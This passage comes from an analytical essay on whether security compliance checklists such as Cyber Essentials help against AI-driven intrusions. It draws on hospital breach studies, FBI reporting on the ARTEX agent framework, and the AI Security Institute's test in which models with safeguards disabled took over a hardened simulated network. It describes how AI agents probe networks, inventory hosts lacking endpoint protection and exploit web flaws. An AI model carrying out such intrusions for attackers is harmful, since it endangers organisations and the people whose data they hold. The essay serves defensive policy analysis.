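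The 88% figure also covers only organisations that had an incident. To learn whether following a list helps, we would need to know how many organisations with and without the controls had no incident. A survey of 500 small firms by the security company ESET doesn't allow that comparison either. Muncaster reports that 49% of the firms had an incident in the past year, mostly because of phishing, unpatched flaws, weak passwords and poor monitoring. Cyber Essentials addresses several of those causes, but the published results don't separate certified firms from the rest.

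Older results may be a poor guide to AI-driven attacks, especially for some controls. A fixed flaw is as useless to an AI agent as to a person, but applying a control to most systems probably protects a firm less once agents search for the systems it doesn't cover. If so, the insurance gap between certified and uncertified firms should narrow most among firms with patchy coverage.

That prediction will be hard to test with the published figures. The first claims data to cover the autumn's attacks will also include the first firms to certify at a discount. A smaller gap could therefore mean either that attackers had improved or that less careful firms had joined. IASME and AIG could tell these explanations apart by reporting claims from firms certified before November 2026 separately from claims by firms that joined later.

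## Whether compliance displaces other security work

Compliance takes staff time and money that critics say would otherwise go to defence. Whether they are right depends on what the organisation would have done with those resources, as two invented cases illustrate.

A firm of 15 people with no security staff pays a contractor for five days to get it certified. The contractor spends four days fixing security problems and one day filling in the form. Without the certification requirement, the firm would not have paid for any security work, so it gains four days of it.

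A hypothetical bank has 50 security staff, and a new rule takes up the time of five of them. One improves a control, while the other four prove to the regulator that existing controls work. If the bank hires nobody, all five leave their previous work and only one is still improving its defences. If it hires five more people, it spends more money but its other security work continues.

Most published figures don't show whether security budgets grow when organisations face a new requirement, or how much of the extra work goes into proving compliance. We would need to know both to tell which case is more typical.

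### How much time compliance takes

The highest figures come from American banks. Warren (2024), in *Testimony of Pat Warren*, told a House subcommittee about a survey of large financial institutions. At several of them, security teams spent more than 70% of their time on regulatory compliance, and security chiefs spent 30% to 50%. Warren spoke for the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the country's leading banks and wanted Congress to reduce overlap between regulators. He didn't say how many firms took part or how many reported these figures. The 70% may also include real defence, since a bank could count a backup test as compliance if a regulator requires it.

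Firms in the survey also said that 25% of the requests they received during examinations were duplicates or similar in scope, but that they could reuse only 30% of their documents because each regulator asked for something slightly different. Suppose a team spends 70% of its time on compliance and these requests take up a quarter of that. Removing them would free 17.5% of the team's time, raising the share left for other work from 30% to 47.5%. This estimate is probably too generous, because compliance involves more than answering requests.

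Warren's most direct evidence of displacement is that several American banks postponed new projects, or preparation for threats from AI and quantum computing, until they had resolved examiners' findings. This isn't necessarily a loss, because banks should probably fix some problems first, such as the unpatched computers and passwords in spreadsheets that the Bank of England's simulated attacks found at major British firms. Other American banks kept their projects on schedule by having staff work exceptionally long hours, which Warren says led to burnout and resignations in many cases.

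The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) covers 86 responses to a White House inquiry into overlapping rules. Many respondents said they had spent less on their security programmes because they had to pay to comply with several sets of rules on the same risk. Critics of compliance make the same claim, but many of the responses came from companies and trade associations that would gain from simpler rules, and the office says the summaries don't represent its own views. A financial industry council reported that many security chiefs spend 30% to more than 50% of their time on compliance. This is close to Warren's figure, but both come from bodies that represent the same industry.

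The US Government Accountability Office has heard similar complaints. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* summarises the views of 12 industry representatives who met in May 2025, and GAO convened seven more that September. CU Times (2026) reports that participants from several sectors said overlapping rules took significant time and resources away from strengthening defences. They also asked for measurable ways to judge whether security mandates work, which would help to test their complaint. Geller (2026) reports in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* that representatives of three sectors in the latest round said conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder.

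These panels are small and collect opinions, so GAO's analysis of the rules themselves is better evidence that the overlap exists. GAO checked whether each regulation required companies to report incidents, audits or security plans. Cybersecurity Dive quotes GAO's warning that companies may have to "conduct multiple compliance audits that could vary in scope, depth, and methodology". But counting overlapping rules doesn't show how many hours they take, or what staff would have done instead.

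### Voluntary and required spending in hospitals

Two studies of American hospitals compare security spending with later breaches. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, separated proactive investment, made before a breach, from reactive investment, made after one. They also looked at whether the organisation was under a legal requirement. Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, gives the sample as 2,386 hospitals over five years.

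The researchers counted controls such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. As a check, they repeated the analysis using the controls' estimated costs and got consistent results. The table shows the cost-based results as hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which organisations suffer security failures. A ratio of 0.96 means a rate 4% lower.

| Comparison | Hazard ratio | What it means |
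|---|---|---|
| One more unit of proactive investment, without a legal requirement | 0.960 | 4% fewer failures |
| One more unit of proactive investment, with a legal requirement | 0.991 (calculated from the published estimates) | About 1% fewer |
| One more unit of reactive investment, without a legal requirement | 0.998 | No detectable effect |
| Having a legal requirement, at zero investment | 0.212 | 79% fewer |

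Extra security spending therefore seems to achieve much less when the law requires it. Temple University's course summary, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, suggests this is because organisations under a mandate try to satisfy it instead of analysing the threats they face. If so, compliance would reduce how much organisations think about threats, as well as the time they have for other security work.

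But the last row suggests an explanation more favourable to mandates. Among organisations that had invested little, those under a legal requirement had far fewer failures. Perhaps the law had already made them take the most useful measures, leaving fewer failures for further spending to prevent. The published estimates fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that mandates make people careless.

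Neither explanation is well established. The estimated difference between spending with and without a requirement is slightly less than twice its standard error, so chance could account for it. The true value of the 79% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 94%. Nobody assigned hospitals to invest early or late, and well-run hospitals may do more of everything. Kwon and Johnson included a statistical correction for this self-selection, but it depends on assumptions about why organisations invest. The study also doesn't follow staff or money from one task to another, so it can't show that required spending replaced other security work.

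### Hospitals that buy security for show

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) examines whether it matters how a hospital adopts technology. The paper calls adoption symbolic if the hospital does it mainly to look legitimate and leaves its daily work unchanged, and substantive if staff build the technology into their routines. Critics expect compliance to produce symbolic adoption.

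The researchers followed American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, starting with 3,998 and ending with 5,882, and identified 938 breaches. They measured each hospital's security investment by counting how many of about ten technologies it had, from antivirus software to fingerprint scanners, and gave every technology the same weight.

The researchers couldn't observe whether adoption was symbolic, so they used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the years. They then checked what kind of hospital was in each group. Hospitals in the group where that likelihood rose fast tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious, and to belong to smaller chains. Theory predicted most of this, so the researchers labelled the group symbolic. They had expected teaching hospitals to be in it too, but found the opposite.

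In the model, the yearly probability of a breach by 2013 was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group. This is weaker evidence against security for show than it seems, because the model used the breach records to form the groups, so one group was bound to have a worse record. The symbolic group must also have been small, no more than about one hospital in 20, because only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013.

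The more useful question is whether security technology worked better in the substantive group. The estimates don't show that it did:

| Change in the odds of a breach with each extra technology | Symbolic group | Substantive group |
|---|---|---|
| In 2005 | 11% lower (could be chance) | 46% higher |
| Further change each year | 6% higher | 2% higher (could be chance) |
| In 2013, calculated from the two rows above | 43% higher | 72% higher |

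In both groups, hospitals with more security technology had more breaches. Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about new defences may attract hackers, or that hackers may take the technology as a sign of valuable data. To check whether breaches had instead led hospitals to buy the technology, they used investment in one year to predict breaches in later years, and the results hardly changed. This test doesn't rule out the possibility that hospitals with more to steal both buy more protection and attract more attacks.

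The way they counted breaches may also have shaped the groups. When a hospital chain had a breach, they counted every hospital in it as breached, and so found 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010 where Kwon and Johnson had found 234. For-profit hospitals had about 83 times the odds of being in the symbolic group. One or two breaches at for-profit chains could explain part of that, whatever the hospitals' attitude to security.

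The distinction between symbolic and substantive adoption is still sensible, and it fits what payment card assessors say about companies that fix things just before an inspection. But the study is weak evidence that compliance causes symbolic adoption, because the researchers measured neither.

### Where a requirement brings new money

Supporters of compliance requirements say the requirements help managers get security funding that a board would otherwise refuse. An IT manager who has asked for multifactor authentication for three years without success has a much better argument if the firm will lose a government contract without it. The claim is plausible for small firms, which often have nobody responsible for requesting security spending.

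The best evidence that compliance helps organisations with weak security comes from another hospital study, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013). The study used data from 243 hospitals and simultaneously estimated how compliance affected security and how breaches affected compliance. Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations but made no difference in those with mature ones.

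We would expect this from the examples of the invented firm and bank. A hospital that has never organised its security has to do something new to comply, while one that already has the controls mostly has to document them. However, the study measured compliance by the hospitals' own perception, and 243 hospitals is a fairly small sample to divide by maturity. The result also concerns security, and doesn't show that any board approved a larger budget.

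There is less evidence on budgets. Many firms first got Cyber Essentials certification because a government contract required it, but nobody compared their security budgets before and after they were certified.

Some critics of compliance concede that it has helped. Warren told Congress that regulations had certainly played a role in protecting banks. The Aerospace Industries Association told the Office of the National Cyber Director that regulation was appropriate and necessary for a minimum baseline, and that its members wanted simpler rules rather than weaker security. These statements deserve some weight because both were asking for a lighter burden and had little reason to praise the rules.

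Whether compliance displaces other security work at a small firm may depend largely on how many checklists the firm has to meet. The association for American defence contractors told the same inquiry that small and medium-sized businesses often have limited resources for multiple compliance schemes. A firm may install updates and remove old accounts to meet its first checklist. If a third checklist covers the same controls in different words, the firm will mostly be writing another set of answers, and the person who writes them may be the only one who knows how to install the updates.

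### Whether AI tools give the time back

Companies can now use AI to do some of the compliance paperwork. The software typically connects to a company's systems, collects evidence such as settings and access records, matches it to each requirement and drafts the answers. Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that AI-driven compliance makes it less important than ever to fix inefficient American rules. Language models should be good at some of this work, such as rewriting an answer written for one regulator to suit another, a task that banks say takes up their time.

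It is less clear that the hours saved will go to defence. A company could use them to look for unprotected systems, or it could employ fewer people. Regulators and customers might also ask for more evidence once it takes less time to produce. AI-written answers won't fix the problems examiners find, either. The banks that postponed preparing for AI threats were waiting to resolve such problems, and a tool that only drafts documents would have left them with most of the repairs still to make.

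The available survey evidence doesn't settle whether compliance displaces other security work. Security Magazine's *94.2% of CISOs say CCM could improve compliance and security* (2025) reports on a survey of around 200 security chiefs by the CISO Society, a professional group, and RegScale. CCM is continuous controls monitoring, in which software keeps checking whether controls are in place. RegScale sells compliance automation, so it benefits if security chiefs like CCM. Nearly all of those surveyed think CCM could help, but that doesn't show how many hours it saves or what people do with the time saved.

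RegScale's own report on the survey gives a better reason for monitoring, which is that records of past compliance are of little use if they don't reflect current security. An auditor's sample can miss the few servers that lack an urgent update, but software that checks every server's settings each night can list them by morning. The auditor can use that list as evidence, and the administrator can use it to find the servers that need updating.

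Compliance work of this kind is itself defence, but someone needs time to act on the list, and the software can't check a server that nobody has connected to it. The software also needs access to many systems, which makes it worth attacking, so the company should let it read settings but not change them.

### When compliance adds to defence

A requirement is most likely to strengthen defence when an organisation lacks the controls and has to change something on its computers to pass. It is most likely to weaken defence when a security team of fixed size already has the controls and must prove it repeatedly. The same rule can therefore help a small supplier and hinder a large bank.

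AI attackers probably widen this difference, because they make the supplier's lack of basic protections more dangerous and make it riskier for the bank to take people off the search for its last few unprotected systems. The hospital data end in 2013, so they cannot be used to test this.

Regulators could use reciprocity to reduce the burden on the bank without weakening the rule for the supplier. One regulator would accept another's finding that a company meets a shared requirement, so a bank that had shown one examiner it uses multifactor authentication properly would not have to prove it again to the next. Warren and many respondents to the White House inquiry favour this approach, and the White House office planned a pilot in one part of a critical infrastructure sector.

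Reciprocity would save time that AI drafting tools can't, because nobody would have to collect or read the second set of answers. But it makes the first examination matter more. Trustwave certified Target less than eight weeks before attackers broke in, and if every other assessor relies on a mistake like that, nobody else will look for it. Regulators could spend part of the time they save testing whether the controls work.

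## What AI-driven intrusions have exploited

Reports of break-ins from 2026 are a more direct test of baseline lists than older breach data, because they describe how attackers with AI agents got in. The most detailed record of the weaknesses these attackers exploited is the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a 13 November notice about one of the attack frameworks that CISA names.

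ARTEX has no model of its own, so the attacker has to connect one. The installations investigators examined mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which cost little and had no visible safeguards against requests presented as security testing.

A developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX for authorised testing. The FBI dates the release to July 2026, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remain available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

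### What attackers did with the frameworks

Criminals used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and took personal information about some 67,000 people. Google found that attackers had used Cairn, a similar framework, against aerospace organisations (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*). Greig describes another campaign, found by Amazon's researchers, in which attackers stole credentials for AI models. They used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys, at the victims' expense.

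In some of these intrusions, attackers gained privileged access in under three hours, according to the FBI. Canadian officials say they saw the same speed in attacks on cloud systems, though the two agencies may be describing some of the same incidents. Neither agency presents this speed as typical.

Nobody has published a count of the victims. In *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), a CISA spokesperson declines to say how many federal agencies attackers have breached with these frameworks. Greig lists recent breaches at five American government departments, the CIA and the FBI, but doesn't say which of them involved AI. He also cites a Reuters report in which incident response firms said they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. AI is a plausible cause of the rise, but the firms' figures cover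 breaches of every kind.

The record probably overrepresents careless attackers. An attacker who leaves a control panel open to the internet is easier to study than one who hides it, and the FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy enough to set off alerts. Most recorded intrusions also succeeded, so they show which gaps attackers used but provide little evidence of how often attackers met a working control and gave up.

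### Whether attackers entered 2,250 customers' systems

The FBI's largest number comes from an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service from a company that makes software for managing other organisations' computers. Microsoft attributes the attack to Chinese state-backed hackers using ARTEX, according to Greig.

Two copies of the FBI's notice differ on what happened next. The one on the FBI's own site says the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants" (a tenant is one customer's separate area of a cloud service). In Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the notice dated 19 November, the same sentence says the compromise resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to those tenants. The surrounding text is almost identical, so the FBI probably corrected the sentence after first publishing it. Without an explanation from the FBI, the safer reading is that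 attackers tried to get into more than 2,250 tenants and succeeded in an unknown number.

The FBI hasn't published whether the attackers got in or most of the sign-ins failed, so the incident could count for or against checklists of baseline controls. If the attackers got in, access through a trusted supplier got them past whatever controls the customers had. If most of the sign-ins failed, something stopped them, and multifactor authentication would be an obvious candidate.

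### How the weaknesses compare with a baseline list

The FBI lists 15 methods ARTEX users used to get into networks, and others they used once inside. The table compares the main methods with Cyber Essentials, a typical baseline checklist. Some of the comparisons are a matter of judgement, and a stricter checklist would block more of the methods.

| Weakness | Would Cyber Essentials close it? | Reason |
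|---|---|---|
| Weak administrator passwords | Yes | It restricts password guessing and requires multifactor authentication on cloud services |
| Web flaws in bought software, once the vendor has issued a fix | Yes | Serious fixes are due within 14 days |
| Leaked passwords and stolen settings for remote access | Partly | Multifactor authentication is compulsory on cloud services, but not on every other system |
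| Suppliers' stolen logins, and links that partners' accounts can use | Partly | A firm can limit what a supplier's account reaches, but can't secure the supplier |
| Cloud roles with too much power | Partly | The rule on least access is mainly about people's accounts |
| Old or neglected systems | Partly | The rules apply to them, but only help if someone remembers they exist |
| Computers without endpoint protection | Partly | Anti-malware software is one permitted option, but a basic product may block less |
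| Web flaws in software the organisation wrote itself | No | The scheme excludes custom-written parts of web applications |
| Administrator passwords left in a website's code | No | Same exclusion, if the organisation wrote the site |
| Authentication keys that nobody had replaced | No | There is no specific rule on replacing keys |

Every weakness in the table is familiar, but a familiar weakness may still be missing from the baseline list. Supporters of such lists would probably expect more rows marked "yes", because British and American agencies keep finding that attackers use familiar weaknesses.

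### Flaws in an organisation's own software

Eleven of the FBI's 15 entries are programming flaws in websites and the interfaces behind them. They include pages that let anyone upload a file, interfaces that don't check the caller's identity, and forms that pass a visitor's text to the database as a command. The other four are two kinds of weak or stolen login and two kinds of trusted link from a supplier or partner. Missing updates don't appear in any of the 15 entries, although some of the web flaws may have been in commercial products for which an update was available.

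The FBI lists kinds of weakness without saying how often attackers used each, so the list doesn't show that 11 out of 15 break-ins used web flaws. There are also many more names for web flaws than for bad passwords. Weak passwords could account for most of the intrusions and still take up only one line of the list.

Even so, the claim that AI agents exploit *known* weaknesses is ambiguous, because a type of flaw can be well known even when nobody has found a particular instance of it. Security specialists have known for decades that a badly written form can expose a database. But if a regional office wrote its own booking site five years ago, it may be that nobody knows its form has this flaw until an agent finds it, and there is no vendor to announce the flaw or issue an update.

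CISA is therefore right that the frameworks bring no new techniques, but installing updates promptly would not necessarily have stopped them. A firm could install every update on the day of release and still have an unsafe booking site. It needs someone to test or rewrite the site, and either costs more than confirming on a checklist that updates are installed. Longer lists, such as PCI DSS and the CIS Controls, do address the security of an organisation's own software. Cyber Essentials is meant for firms that may not employ a programmer, so its exclusion of such software is understandable, though many small firms pay someone to build them a website.

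Requiring staff to log in through a separate gateway before they can reach the booking site is a familiar control that works even if nobody knows about the flaw, because an outsider's agent can't test the site's forms. It is poorly suited to a site meant for the public, and it moves some of the risk to the gateway, since ARTEX users also got in with stolen settings for remote access. But it works for employee applications and sales tools that never needed to be reachable from the internet, and the FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding those.

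### Supplier links and forgotten systems

ARTEX's agents can map which organisations trust each other, then attack a weaker company to reach a stronger one. In the recorded cases, attackers used a vendor's stolen credentials or a partner's cloud account that had standing permission to connect to the victim's systems. These intrusions could have succeeded even if the victim's own login page was secure, because the attackers used access the victim had already granted to a vendor or partner.

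A firm can also acquire this weakness by following good advice. A small firm that wants backups might sensibly buy a cloud backup service, which gives the provider a path into its data. The ConnectWise attack was on customers of such a service. Backups are still worth having, but the firm should treat the provider's account like any other powerful account and limit it to what backups require.

The firm's own certificate does little to improve the provider's security. Requiring suppliers to certify, as the wealth manager St James's Place asked its network to do, addresses the problem more directly. This works best with suppliers that depend on the customer, and a firm of 15 people can't make a large software company certify.

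Checklists can also miss systems that a firm has forgotten. The FBI names supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, legacy services and applications that different business units set up separately. Most controls on a baseline list would help protect these, but the person who fills in the form answers only for the systems they know about. If a sales team set up a customer portal in 2019 and the last person who looked after it has left, the firm may sincerely believe it installs every urgent update within 14 days while the portal gets none.

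An attacking agent searches for systems that respond over the internet and may find the portal even if it is missing from the firm's records. This gives the agent an advantage over the person completing the assessment. The simplest way for the firm to remove that advantage is to run the same kind of search on itself before answering the questions.

### Looking for the unprotected computer

The best evidence on how agents deal with a working control concerns endpoint protection, software on each computer that watches for suspicious activity and blocks it. Inside one or more victims' networks, ARTEX users listed where this software was running so they could find Windows computers without CrowdStrike's Falcon, a widely used product. The FBI also reports that endpoint protection blocked several attempts to move to domain controllers, the servers that manage everyone's accounts.

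These entries support both sides. The control stopped the agents where it was present, even though they tried several methods, which is good evidence that baseline protections can still defeat this kind of attacker. The inventory also confirms that agents deliberately look for coverage gaps, which until now was mostly an inference from how the software works.

The FBI arranges its findings by stage of attack, so we can't tell whether the blocked attempts and the inventory belong to the same intrusion. We also don't know whether the agents found an unprotected computer or what they gained from it. If they searched after being blocked, they would be a clear example of an adaptive attacker, but if they searched first and were blocked anyway, protection may have covered every computer that was useful to them.

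### Stolen passwords and simple defences

Some of the year's incidents fit the agencies' case much better. According to industry reporting summarised by GAO, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign in February 2026. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into several devices, which had weak passwords and no multifactor authentication.

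This case strongly supports using a baseline checklist. AI let an unskilled person attack at a scale that would once have required more people or more knowledge, but the compromised devices lacked two of the most common checklist controls.

GAO's summary covers only the compromised devices, so the case shows that the missing controls mattered but not how well the same controls worked on other devices. It is also unclear what the attacker did on reaching a device that had them. If the attacker moved on, the controls protected that device's owner but shifted the attack to someone else. If the attacker looked for another way in, a password rule alone would have been less reassuring.

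AI models have also reached real systems with no criminal involved. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they used basic methods, such as trying exposed credentials. These were capable models from leading developers, so they used basic methods because those worked, not because they lacked the ability to try harder ones.

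That limits what we can learn from the incident record about well-defended organisations, as it did with the Bank of England's tests. Learning more requires removing the easy routes and testing whether the model still gets in.

### A network with no planted flaw

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and set three OpenAI models to attack it. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

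AISI's earlier ranges, as such simulations are called, contained a weak route that the designers had planted for models to find. One of them, The Last Ones, imitated a small, poorly defended company. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. Zero Energy has no planted route. Its designers followed many standard defensive practices, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a threat-modelled network that had been through a security design review. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

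The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest description of its defences. The network has separate domains for the corporate, management and research sides of the business, a dedicated computer for the most privileged administrative work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI told it only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain.

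| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. People spent five months building the Zero Energy range, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Some news coverage compared the run with those five months, but nobody has reported how long skilled human attackers would take to break into the range.

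AISI was most struck by the models' methods. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. An ARTEX agent adapts differently, by trying the next item in a large stock of known methods. Advocates of baseline lists should worry most about the Astra models' kind of adaptation. A list can help a company close the routes that attackers are known to use, but it can't include a route that the people who wrote it, the network's designers and the expert reviewers all failed to notice.

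The result casts just as much doubt on planning defences around attackers' methods. Zero Energy's designers modelled the threats with expert help, and the AI models still got through.

### How far the result applies to real companies

Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection, but no security team was watching and neither people nor AI responded to alerts. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access once someone noticed them.

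This is a serious limitation, because a median of 15.4 hours gives defenders reasonable time to react. A large bank with staff on duty all night might have cut the models off long before they finished. The simulation may be more realistic for many smaller companies. Cyber Essentials doesn't require monitoring, so a certified firm could have good preventive controls and nobody looking at the alerts. Zero Energy also had nobody looking at the alerts, though it was much better designed than most.

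Several other conditions made the models' task easier:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- A fault in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers.
- The designers turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because it worked badly inside the simulation.
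- The systems had only those updates that were available before September 2026.

The router fault matters most when comparing the test with a real attack. The models had no login, but AISI says they effectively began with an intruder's foothold in the network. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence about what happens after an intruder gets in than about how hard it is to get in. For the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside the network and from inside it separately.

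The missing updates matter more for the argument about lists. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, so the network was at least ten weeks behind on updates. Vendors release fixes for serious flaws every month, and a real company this far behind would almost certainly fail Cyber Essentials' 14-day rule. The network the models defeated therefore didn't comply with the list, because its updates fell short even though its design was stronger than the list demands. If the models' route depended on a flaw that vendors fixed in September or October, a fully updated network might have held out for longer.

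In other ways the range may have been harder to attack than a real company. It was small and had no cloud services, no real users to phish and none of the old systems that most organisations accumulate, such as a forgotten sales portal. Internet access was off throughout. AISI regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks better software around the models, bigger budgets or a human guide could all improve them.

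GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attacks on Zero Energy, so it can beat that network reliably. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78 to the twelfth power). But all 12 attacks were on one network, so they don't show what share of other hardened networks the model would beat. A single overlooked weakness in Zero Energy's design might explain every success.

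GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, though AISI notes that it might have with more time or different instructions. Its successors, tested within months, succeeded in every completed run on this network, even though its controls had not changed.

### Flaws that nobody knew about, outside the laboratory

There is less evidence that criminals or spies are doing the same. In the closest case, Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had used Cairn, an AI framework, while breaching several universities in Asia and may have discovered a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. Greig treats the discovery as an allegation. If Amazon is right, an AI framework has already found a flaw that the universities could not have fixed by installing updates quickly. This is only one possible case, and in many others attackers used a bad password or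 an unsafe website.

Cost and access probably explain much of the difference. The attackers in the FBI's notice mostly ran cheap models, while AISI used some of the most capable models with their safeguards off. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that GPT-6.2 Astra launched with tighter safeguards on risky security work. According to Thesis9, a more permissive version is available only to approved security users, whom OpenAI monitors.

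Those restrictions apply to OpenAI's models and won't bind an attacker who downloads a comparable model. AISI's reporting suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the leading models. Counting from the November test, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's result between about March and May 2027. The lag is an estimate from past models and may not hold for this skill.

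### The NCSC's response on 1 December

The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as AISI's results. In it, Peter Haigh writes that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Only a week earlier, the agency had expressed confidence in established controls.

The two posts are compatible because they concern different attackers. The first describes criminals and state hackers who run the frameworks on whatever model they can get. The second covers what the strongest models can already do and what attackers may soon be able to do with open ones. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027, and that it considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

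The agency warns against concluding from Zero Energy that AI can now reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework. It expects such attacks to be detectable.

The remark about Cyber Essentials is the NCSC's most direct statement on whether the list helps against these models. The judgement is reasonable, since a network with default passwords and old software must be easier to enter than one without. But Zero Energy doesn't test it, because AISI attacked a single design and had no weaker or stronger network to compare it with. AISI could measure how much each adds by running a range twice, once with only the Cyber Essentials controls and once with monitoring and a response team as well.

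According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC's advice starts with systems that face the internet. Organisations should disconnect those that don't need to be exposed and put many of the rest behind a login gateway. They should replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and until then assume an intruder may already be inside. The agency then recommends passkeys (logins that rely on a device instead of a password), tested backups and practice in responding to incidents for the rest of the network.

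Nearly everything here appears on one baseline list or another, but the order is different. Cyber Essentials gives its five headings equal weight and requires a firm to satisfy them all, whereas the NCSC now tells organisations to start by reducing the number of things that can be attacked. That fits the incident record well. Taking an old supplier portal off the internet protects a firm against a missing update, a weak password or an undiscovered bug in the portal, without the firm needing to know which of these it has.

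## What gaps and delays cost against a fast, exhaustive attacker

The NCSC's advice to deal with exposed systems first makes sense if attackers can try all of them with little effort. Being able to search so easily also changes the value of a control that a firm has on most but not all of its systems.

Suppose a firm has a control on 490 of its 500 systems, which leaves ten coverage gaps. An attacker who tries 20 systems at random has about a one in three chance of finding a gap, but an attacker who tries all 500 is certain to find one.

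| Systems without the control | Chance of finding a gap in 20 tries | In 100 tries | In 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | Over 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 34% | 90% | 100% |
| 1 | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Leaving one awkward old server alone used to be a fairly sensible choice for a manager, because closing nine of the firm's ten gaps gave most of the benefit against an attacker with time for 20 tries. An attacker who tries everything will find the remaining gap, so the firm gains nothing until it closes the last one, which lowers the chance of a break-in from 100% to zero.

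These figures depend on several assumptions:

- One gap is enough to get in, and a system with the control never lets the attacker in.
- The attacker can reach all 500 systems and recognises a gap on trying it.
- The attacker chooses systems at random.
- Nobody notices the failed tries and stops the attack.

Assuming that attackers choose targets at random understates the danger, since ARTEX users looked up which computers lacked endpoint protection. The assumption about which systems an attacker can reach could overstate or understate it. Most firms expose only some of their systems to the internet, so an outsider has fewer to try. But if a firm exposes 20 systems, an attacker with time for only 20 tries can check them all.

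The assumption that nobody notices matters most. Suppose each failed try has a 1% chance of prompting someone to cut the attacker off. With ten gaps among 500 systems, finding the first would take about 45 tries on average, and the attacker succeeds about 69% of the time. With one gap, finding it would take about 250 tries, and the attacker succeeds only about 20% of the time. Closing nine of the ten gaps is therefore worthwhile, provided somebody is watching. If agents become quieter, the 1% chance will fall, and closing those gaps will help less.

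### Adding a second layer

Now suppose the firm divides its network so that an intruder who gets into one system has only a one in five chance of reaching the server that holds customer records. In an undivided network, any intruder can reach it. The table assumes that nobody interrupts the attack and that each gap gives the intruder a separate one in five chance.

| Gaps | Network | Chance of losing the records: 20 tries | 500 tries |
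|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | Undivided | 34% | 100% |
| Ten | Divided | 8% | 89% |
| One | Undivided | 4% | 100% |
| One | Divided | 0.8% | 20% |

For a firm with one gap, dividing the network used to lower the risk by about three percentage points, which might not have been worth the effort. Against an exhaustive attacker, it lowers the risk by 80 points. Once entry is almost certain, the firm can reduce its losses only by limiting what an intruder can do next.

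But the firm with ten gaps still loses its records 89% of the time, because the attacker gets ten attempts at the inner barriers. Good inner barriers don't make up for neglecting the outer ones.

The 89% figure assumes the ten chances are independent, and often they won't be. If all ten routes to the server pass through one firewall rule, that rule either stops the intruder every time or never does, and the risk stays at 20%. A shared administrator password has the opposite effect, since an intruder who finds it on any laptop can use it on all of them.

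CISA advises organisations to give public-facing appliances access only to the internal resources they need. An attacker who breaks into a remote-access device can then reach only those resources, not the whole network.

### When it makes sense to wait for an attack

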